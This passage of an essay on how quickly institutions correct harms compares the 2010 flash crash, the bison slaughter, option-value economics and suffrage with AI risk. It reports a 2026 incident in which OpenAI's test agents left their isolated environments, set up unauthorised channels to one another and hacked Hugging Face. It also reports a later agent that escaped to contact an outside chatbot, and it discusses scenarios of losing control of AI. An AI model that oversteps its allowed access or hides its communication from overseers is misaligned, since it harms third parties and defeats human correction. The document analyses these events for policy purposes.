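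American exchanges also had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it wasn't triggered on May 6. Its lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell 9.2 percent that day, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020). Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 percent and switched to the S&P 500. The new version stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

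After the flash crash, regulators took five weeks to agree on new rules, and another crash could have happened in that time. Once the rules were in place, the correction delay in any later crash would be only seconds. An institution that decides slowly can therefore still control something fast, if it chooses its response before the event and has a machine carry it out.

Preset halts have weaknesses too. The threshold may be wrong, as the market-wide one was. The trading firms' private pauses were also preset corrections, and although each made sense for the firm using it, together they removed most of the buyers from the market. An exchange also works under unusually good conditions, because it can detect trouble by monitoring one number, the price, and all the trades it wants to stop pass through its own computers.

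### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

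OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to July 11 to 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and 13. Even spread over five full days, that is nearly 150 an hour. This is fast for a human intruder but far slower than the flash crash's 2,000 contracts a second, and people would have had time to step in if they had known about the attack.

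The first unauthorized message between agents dates from May 12. In late May, about 46 days before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what that team had seen. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally wiped the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8, when OpenAI's timeline records the rebuilding as complete, agents had found another way to communicate. The company had repaired the software fault within days, but without recognizing what the agents were using it to do.

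Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The account of those weeks rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), however, OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

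The following table counts days from July 11.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 | Disclosure by the victim |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 | Voluntary |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 | Voluntary |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 | Voluntary |
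| August 18 | OpenAI announces a training pause | 38 | Voluntary |
| August 26 | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish reports | 46 | Voluntary |
| September 6 | News of a California investigation | 57 | Official inquiry |
| September 9 | US senators send questions | 60 | Official inquiry |
| By September 25 | OpenAI announces a wider pause | 76 | Voluntary |
| October 14 | News of EU requests for information | 95 | Official inquiry |
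| November 6 | The EU sends further questions | 118 | Official inquiry |
| November 16 | California sues | 128 | Request for a binding order |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after the attack ended, and in the meantime its agents were breaking into its internal networks. It then moved quickly by the standards of most industries, taking a month and a half to publish a detailed account, whereas the Beaver committee's final report came nearly two years after the London fog.

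The damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests, and that it had found no effect on other customers' models or data. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about delay than about how bad such an episode can get.

### Voluntary steps and binding ones

Every step in the table that changed how OpenAI trained or tested its models was OpenAI's own choice. The company said on August 18 that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). This was a real sacrifice for a company in a race with others. But OpenAI decided when to end the hold,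 and did so two days after the investigation reports came out and before any of the official inquiries in the table had become public.

A second episode tested the improved safeguards on September 20, when an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI had cut the time to detection from weeks to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came from waiting for a person. The Chicago exchange avoided that wait in 2010 by linking detection directly to a halt. OpenAI wrote in August that safeguards must operate at the speed of the agents.

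By September 25 the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the September 20 episode, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. A company can evidently make expensive corrections without being ordered to, but outsiders had no way to make OpenAI take these steps or to stop it from reversing them.

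Officials responded mostly with questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen, due October 1, and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission also has an inquiry into several AI companies, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it was not a response to that disclosure (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026).

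Europe's AI Act, already in force, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that OpenAI had done so, as had its competitor Anthropic, whose agents had also broken out of tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the reports did not give her officials an overall picture, and that the officials had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office, which supervises compliance, asked both companies for information in October and sent more specific questions on November 6. Virkkunen said that requests for information are always the first step and that formal investigations can follow.

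It isn't settled whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents were in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during tests, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may dispute this in court, which would add to the delay.

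California has gone furthest. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The suit may take years. The state already had some hold over the company. When Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement did not prevent the attack. Like a trading halt, it was set in advance, but it depended on people to notice that something was wrong.

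### How fast capability grows

OpenAI warned in August that many other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have abilities comparable to those of its agents. If so, correcting one company would address only part of the problem, and a test environment that contained last year's models might not contain this year's. This second kind of speed affects correction even when no individual system acts quickly.

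The most widely used measure comes from METR, which collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter horizon, which requires success 80 percent of the time. Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

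With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled between the attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit. Over the 43 months between the London fog and the Clean Air Act, it would grow by a factor of about 1,700. This is not a forecast, since few trends of this kind continue for so long. But if a regulator takes several years to write a rule based on what current systems can do, the rule could be badly out of date by the time it is finished.

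METR warns against relying too heavily on the recent figures. In March 2026 it changed an assumption in its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also says its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in the spring it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The measurement has therefore become unreliable for the systems regulators would most want to know about. A time horizon also measures the length of task a model can finish, not speed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Two models with the same horizon may change the world at very different rates, depending on what people let them do.

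### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and the slower reorganization of whole industries around them. Only the later stages have large effects on society. Better models speed up the first stage much more than the last, whose pace depends on people, organizations and laws.

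Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors and trained workers differently, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones wherever mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and banks have good reasons not to hand important decisions to a system whose errors they can't predict, and regulators often forbid it.

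They conclude from this that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gave it control over something important. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail there, and its owner would fix it or get rid of it. On this view, the literal-minded driver who runs over pedestrians would never get a license. Slow adoption would thus work as a series of trials, each with limited damage, and give institutions the time to respond that the reassuring argument from history depends on.

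The adoption figures for 2026 mostly support the claim about pace. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Even among programmers, who adopted AI early, it raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according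 to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan reported in September.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is about to transform the whole economy in a few months, but they have limits as evidence. A survey that counts a firm as a user doesn't measure how much the firm relies on AI, and a technology can spread slowly for years and then quickly. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect years of warning for harms that depend on wide use, such as job losses.

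Most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, however, came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and had no plans to release, so it had no customers. The argument about trials also depends on people deciding what a system may control and extending that control as the system earns trust, but OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe all slow a system's spread from its developer to the rest of the world, so they cannot protect against a system that does harm before anyone has adopted it.

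They could reply that the episode confirms their view. OpenAI found a dangerous failure during testing, with safeguards deliberately reduced, and the harm was small. Ordinary security engineering could have prevented the failure. Their essay recommends such engineering, including giving a system only the access its task requires and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit. They also stress the difference between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An agent that can write an exploit but can't reach the internet has the capability without the power. They want policy to concentrate on limiting power.

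This reply is strong as a recommendation but weaker as a prediction, because it relies on developers to do the engineering in time, and OpenAI, with far more money and expertise than most, did not. It also makes safety depend less on slow diffusion and more on control inside the laboratory, where there may be no customers to complain and regulators are still disputing whether their rules apply. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster progress, they agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure and that a very capable general system, if somebody developed and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology.

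Slow adoption of AI gives institutions more time to respond only when the harm cannot occur until organizations adopt AI. The habits that delay the use of AI by regulators, courts and hospitals also delay their defenses against it. A firm that takes five years to reorganize around a new tool may take as long to replace the old software that an AI agent could break into.

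## Irreversibility: harm that a later correction cannot undo

A delay matters less when somebody can repair the damage afterwards. London eventually cleaned its air, but that did not bring back the people who had died. Much of the harm in past cases was just as permanent, which weakens the reassuring argument from history, because that argument assumes most of the harm was repairable.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

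Lead from petrol harmed children's developing brains. Bans on leaded petrol protected later children but could not reverse the damage to those already harmed. Commercial hunters helped to wipe out the passenger pigeon, once among the most numerous birds in North America, and the last one died in 1914. Both harms are irreversible, meaning that no later correction can undo them at any feasible cost. Governments could usually stop the activity that did the harm, but only part of the damage then healed, so the claim that the harm from markets was often reversible is too generous.

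These losses were permanent but limited in size, and parliaments, courts and newspapers could still deal with the next problem. Losing the ability to correct anything would be far worse. If nobody can change the rules or the optimizer's objective any more, all later harm is irreversible, including harm that would once have been easy to repair.

If the river in the factory town can never become cleaner again, welfare after the overseer's 43-month delay stays at 13.56 with the slow optimizer and at 10 with the two faster ones, although 14.14 was attainable. The fastest optimizer also loses its one advantage, the ability to restore a recoverable river quickly.

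Now suppose that the river can recover, but the slow optimizer stops accepting new objectives after two years. Welfare is then 14.07, slightly higher than at the start, and hardly anyone has reason to complain. But the optimizer keeps running, and after 93 months welfare has fallen to 10, the same as with the fast optimizers, because slowness limits permanent harm only if someone eventually intervenes.

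Externalities have caused many permanent harms, but they have hardly ever left a whole society unable to correct them. This may be because such an outcome is very unlikely, or because no market process has been strong enough to cause it. If the second explanation is right, this history is weak evidence about a much stronger optimizer.

### The North American bison, 1871 to 1884

The slaughter of the bison shows that correction can fail badly even when the harm is visible and the remedy is simple. North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to clear them from the land east of the Mississippi, and around 1865 some 10 to 15 million remained on the Great Plains. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison were left there, though most observers had expected a gradual decline like the one in the east.

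Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, attributes the sudden collapse to a new way of making leather. Hunters could already sell bison meat, which spoiled quickly, and the thick winter coats of northern animals, which people used as robes. But tanners did not know how to turn the hides into good commercial leather until 1870 or 1871, when tanners in England and Germany found a cheap method. The tough leather was useful for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines, so hunters could now make money from bison killed anywhere, in any season.

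Hunters arrived in large numbers, and by 1872 the boom was at full scale. Richard Dodge, an army officer, estimated that hunters killed nearly three million bison in Kansas between 1872 and 1874. The southern herd was gone by 1879. Hunting in the north peaked in 1881 or 1882, after the army had defeated the Sioux and the railroad had reached Montana, and the last hides went east in 1884.

In Taylor's model, a hunter earns the price of a hide multiplied by his skill and the size of the herd, and he hunts as long as this exceeds the wage he could earn elsewhere. Hunting stops only when the herd is too small to support even the best hunter. The smallest herd worth hunting is therefore:

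wage elsewhere ÷ (price of a hide × skill of the best hunter)

The new tanning method made hides valuable and so lowered this limit. In a closed market, a flood of hides would have pushed the price down and led some hunters to quit. But bison leather competed with cattle leather around the world. Even in 1875, when the United States exported more than a million bison hides by Taylor's estimate, they made up only 3 or 4 percent of world hide exports. The price hardly moved, so it neither discouraged hunters during the glut nor signaled scarcity later.

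In August 1872 the London *Times* reported that the trade, if it continued, would wipe out the herds within a few years. Many Americans wrote to newspapers and congressmen to object. In June 1874 Congress passed a bill to restrict the hunting of female bison on federal land, about three and a half years after the innovation and roughly as long as Parliament took after the fog. President Grant let the bill die unsigned. His Secretary of the Interior, Columbus Delano, had written that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because he thought it would make the Plains nations depend on farming.

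The government knew how to limit a hunt, as it did with a quota of 100,000 fur seals a year in Alaska. It could not have policed all of the plains, but Taylor points out that a tax on bison hides at the ports would have worked, because nearly all of them went abroad. Federal protection came in the mid-1890s, about a decade after the commercial hunt had ended. Because the delay was partly a matter of political will, the case shows that speed makes a political failure much more damaging, not that speed alone defeats correction. After the veto in 1874, supporters of a protection law had only five years to try again before the southern herd was gone.

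Taylor describes his evidence as largely circumstantial. Nobody counted the bison killed, and American export records did not separate bison hides from cattle hides, so he had to infer the numbers. He estimates that hunters killed almost nine million animals to supply about six million exported hides between 1871 and 1883. As a check, he compared Britain and France, where tanners could use the hides, with Canada, where he found no sign that they could. The American share of British and French hide imports rose by nearly five percentage points during the southern slaughter, but the rise during the northern slaughter was too small to distinguish from chance. Other historians blame the army, the railroads or overhunting by Native Americans, and Canada's smaller herd disappeared by 1879 without the American hide hunters. These disputes are more about the cause than the dates, and whether a correction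 could have come in time depends on the dates.

Bison survived because a few ranchers captured and bred them, and almost all bison alive today descend from five such herds. For the United States, the loss was permanent but limited, and it even improved later correction, since anger at the slaughter helped start the conservation movement. The Plains nations lost much more, because they had relied on the herds for food, clothing and trade. Without the herds, they could no longer hold out against the army, as several generals had hoped, so the slaughter came closer to destroying their ability to correct harm.

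### The value of waiting to learn

Irreversibility should affect decisions before any harm occurs. In the town whose river cannot recover, welfare is highest 1.42 units from the start. Welfare is 14.11 whether the optimizer stops 0.7 units before that point or 0.7 units past it, but the town can later correct only the early stop. A town that is unsure where the best point lies should therefore prefer to stop early and find out more.

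Economists worked out the general principle in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when people may later learn how much it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, people who leave the land alone can still build later, but they can't preserve it once they have built. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

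In a made-up example with two periods, a society must decide whether to scale up a new technology. If it scales up now, it gains 4 in the first period. In the second period, the technology yields 10 with probability 0.7, or a loss of 25 with probability 0.3. If the society waits, it gains nothing in the first period but learns which outcome to expect.

| Choice | Total if the technology is good | Total if it is bad | Expected value |
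|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up now, with no way back | 14 | −21 | 3.5 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Scale up now, with a way back | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is twice as good as scaling up irreversibly, because the society gives up 4 but avoids losing 25 if the news is bad. If it could undo the scaling, it would have no reason to wait, because it could collect the 4 and switch the technology off if the news was bad.

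The last row is 0 because a society that waits and learns nothing would not scale up in the second period, when doing so would yield an average of −0.5. Without learning, scaling up at once is better than waiting because the first-period gain of 4 outweighs that average loss. The option value of waiting is 7, the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it. If waiting had only an even chance of revealing the answer, it would be worth 3.5, the same as scaling up now.

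Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the example, such a planner would average the second-period outcomes to −0.5, add the 4 and approve the scaling. The planner overlooks that a better-informed society would not accept the −25.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the principle holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by Economic Policy, that the case for an AI pause depends on what people would learn during it. Some proposals for a pause don't specify this.

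### Faster growth as a reason for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage they do grows as the technology improves.

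A social planner should adopt the technology in a sector when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The loss covers all future years, discounted to the present.

The probability of a disaster still to come, μ, falls as time passes without one, so adoption becomes worthwhile in more sectors. The best path therefore starts slowly and usually speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is stuck. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent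 a year.

If the technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption because the damage grows faster too, and because a short delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the damages are large, at least as great as the technology's own output. When they are small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

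The 60-year figure depends heavily on the illustration's 4 percent discount rate. To value damage that grows forever, the model divides the initial damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points for the slower technology and 0.2 for the faster, so the same initial damage counts seven times as much with the faster technology. The direction of the result is more credible than the number of years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

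Private firms adopt faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, with one of the most dangerous uses coming first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A uniform tax on the technology can slow adoption in every sector, but it can't change the order. To change the order, a government needs different taxes for different sectors, or a temporary ban in those where the damage would be greatest.

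In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people may recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. But sometimes nobody can discover a problem until someone uses the technology.

### A limit on the rate of scaling

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning about a technology both by doing and by waiting. People learn by doing when they build or deploy more of the technology and see what happens. They learn by waiting when they keep the scale the same and find out more over time, for example because a side effect takes years to appear. Learning by doing risks scaling up a dangerous technology that nobody can scale back down, while waiting postpones the benefits.

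The two-period example also shows why a middle course may be attractive. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a society can learn whether the technology is good by scaling up to a tenth of full scale. If gains and losses are proportional to scale, it earns an expected 0.4 in the first period. In the second, it scales up fully and earns 10 if the technology is good, and loses 2.5 if it is bad. The total expected value is 6.65, compared with 3.5 from scaling up fully at once. This works only if a small trial reveals the danger, so it offers no protection against a harm that appears only at large scale.

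In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. The firm may gain more than society if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad. Either difference makes it too willing to take risks. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. The regulator therefore looks for the policy that gives the best result under the least favorable combination of the firm's knowledge and motives.

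That policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator forbids the firm to exceed the scale the regulator itself would choose given what it knows. It raises the limit when the evidence supports a larger scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes or rules in their model offers a better guarantee.

1. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can't do better than to choose the scale itself, so no policy can guarantee more than this.
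2. The speed limit guarantees at least this much. If the firm scales up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning more. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, a reason strong enough to hold it back is a good reason for society too.

A tax that only makes scaling more expensive provides no such guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe how it can fail. If the harm from a new technology comes in rare disasters, each month without one makes the firm a little more confident. The firm may become just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. A hard cap would stop the firm however confident it was, but under the tax the worst-case loss has no limit.

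The 2026 paper also proves that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later for something clearly better, provided there are finitely many possible levels of technology. This matters because firms have less reason to respect a limit that they expect the government to drop. Slower scaling also gives people time to develop safeguards, which the model can include.

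A worst-case guarantee gives little information about average results, and a regulator who feared every possibility might set the cap very low. The regulator must also be able to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which is difficult when several companies and countries compete. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They also think the 2023 public letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from further scaling and it had not caused significant harm. Their paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but that attack did too little damage to prove them wrong.

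### Steps with AI that may be irreversible

These arguments apply to AI only where a step really is hard to reverse, and the evidence for this varies a great deal.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for published model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, somebody posted the weights online about a week later, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. A developer can reliably withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. How much harm published weights do is much less certain, and depends on what the model can do and how quickly defenses improve.

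There is less evidence about AI systems that keep running outside their developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can leave a test environment and act for days before their developer notices, but not that they could survive once the developer tried to shut them down. Software doesn't need to be intelligent to stay out of control for a long time. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have persisted for years after engineers published a fix. An advanced AI system would need far more computing power than a worm, which would make it harder to hide.

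Institutions may also become unable to work without AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning, but this is an illustration rather than a finding. Dependence on older technology is better documented. No large bank, for example, could now return to paper ledgers. Few companies report that AI has had any effect on their profits, which suggests that most organizations' dependence on it is still shallow. The extreme case would be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them.

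A permanent loss of human control over very capable systems would be the worst of these outcomes, but it also has the weakest evidence. It has never happened, so the case rests on theory and on much milder failures. Experts disagree widely about extreme risks from AI. According to surveys that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite in their 2024 paper, about half of leading AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Among experts and forecasters asked about such risks, the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

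If a model's weights were published, or institutions came to depend on AI, governments could mostly still act, at least at first. They could not if people lost control of AI, which could happen if a system spread beyond anyone's reach. Past experience is least useful for estimating the probability of such a loss of control.

### The permanent costs of delay

In the two-period example, a society that waits loses only the 4 it could have earned. In reality, waiting can also do permanent harm. Tens of millions of people die every year, and if advanced AI would have saved some of them, a later cure will not bring them back.

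The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. In a simple calculation, he supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

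That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't settle when to build it. A short delay may be worthwhile if it makes success more likely. Bostrom therefore also accounts for progress in safety, the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and a preference for earlier benefits. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This fits the argument about learning, because researchers can probably learn more from a month with the actual system than from a month of speculating about it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

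His conclusion depends on how much good superintelligence would do. If it extended life by only 40 years, to 80 in total, the acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97 to 50 percent. The conclusion also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he instead counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

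Even people who care only about the present generation have a reason to treat the risk of waiting too long differently from the risk of going ahead too early. A society that has waited too long can still go ahead, although it can't recover the lives lost in the meantime. If it goes ahead too early and loses control, it may never get to make another decision. But this favors waiting only while waiting produces knowledge or better safeguards. Otherwise, the deaths continue and the eventual risk stays the same.

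## Political voice and economic leverage: why the harmed were heard

The Clean Air Act passed and the bill to protect the bison failed partly because of who had been harmed. The Londoners who breathed the smoke could vote for members of the House of Commons. The Plains nations, who lost the most from the slaughter, had almost no say in American elections, and President Grant had little reason to respond to people who wanted the bison protected.

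### Exit, voice and leverage

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or state they deal with gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and press for change (voice). The threat of leaving makes a complaint more persuasive, but easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which did not improve when trucks took much of their business, because the most demanding customers had left and stopped complaining, and public money covered the losses.

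Leaving a market or a place does little to stop an externality. Someone who lives downstream of a dye works but has never bought its cloth can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. They could move away, but the river would stay dirty. People harmed by an externality therefore need some other leverage over the polluter, or over a government that can regulate it.

Political voice is the ability of people who are harmed to complain, organize, sue and vote in ways that decision-makers must answer. Leverage is the ability to inflict losses on firms or states by withholding work, purchases, taxes or compliance. Voice relies on rules, such as those that make a minister face the next election or a judge hear a case. Leverage can work without such rules, as long as the firm or state needs what people are withholding. A protest march expresses a complaint, and it also exerts leverage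 if it closes a port.

In 1955, officials in Montgomery, Alabama, kept most Black residents from voting. But Black residents made up about three quarters of the bus company's passengers, and on December 5 they stopped riding its segregated buses. The boycott lasted 381 days and cost the company much of its income, yet the city did not give way. Segregation on the buses ended because four Black women sued and the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in their favor. The boycott still mattered because it held the movement together and kept the dispute in the news. Voice and leverage usually work together like this, so it is hard to tell how much either achieves alone.

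### Women's votes and children's lives

Women's suffrage in the United States comes closer to a test of political voice alone, because women gained the right to vote on a particular date while their work and spending stayed much the same.

In American cities in 1900, about one child in five died before the age of five. Bacteriologists had recently shown that simple habits, such as boiling milk and washing hands, would prevent many of these deaths. Women's organizations led the campaigns to teach these habits and wanted public money for the work.

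Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used the fact that states adopted women's suffrage at different times. Wyoming adopted it in 1869, while still a territory, and 29 of the 48 states let women vote in at least some elections before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the right nationwide in 1920. If women's votes saved children, child deaths should have fallen below their previous trend soon after each state adopted suffrage, a pattern that a single national event could not produce.

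Legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local public health spending rose suddenly. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The entire decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent. If general prosperity had been the cause, we would expect other kinds of death to have fallen too.

Mortality did not change unusually just before the suffrage laws passed, and the effects were similar in states that chose suffrage and states that had it forced on them by the Nineteenth Amendment. These checks exclude the most obvious alternative explanations, such as that states that already cared more about children were quicker to let women vote, but they don't exclude every one. Fox (2011) supports the middle step in the account. In 68 cities over ten years, spending on health education appears to have reduced infant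 mortality more than spending on poverty relief did.

The vote gave women influence partly because politicians expected them to use it, even before it was clear how they would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for health education for mothers, and historians attribute its passage largely to fear that women would punish opponents at the polls. No women's bloc appeared, the American Medical Association lobbied against the program, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929.

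Other people's votes can also help those who have none. Literacy tests, poll taxes and fear of reprisals kept most Black women in the South from voting after 1920. Even so, Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, found that Black children who spent their whole childhood under women's suffrage gained about 0.9 years of schooling, on top of an earlier average of 5.2. However, when local school spending in the South rose by 10 percent, it rose by 10 percent for white schools but only 5 or 6 percent for Black schools. The extra schooling also did not raise the later earnings of Black Southerners.

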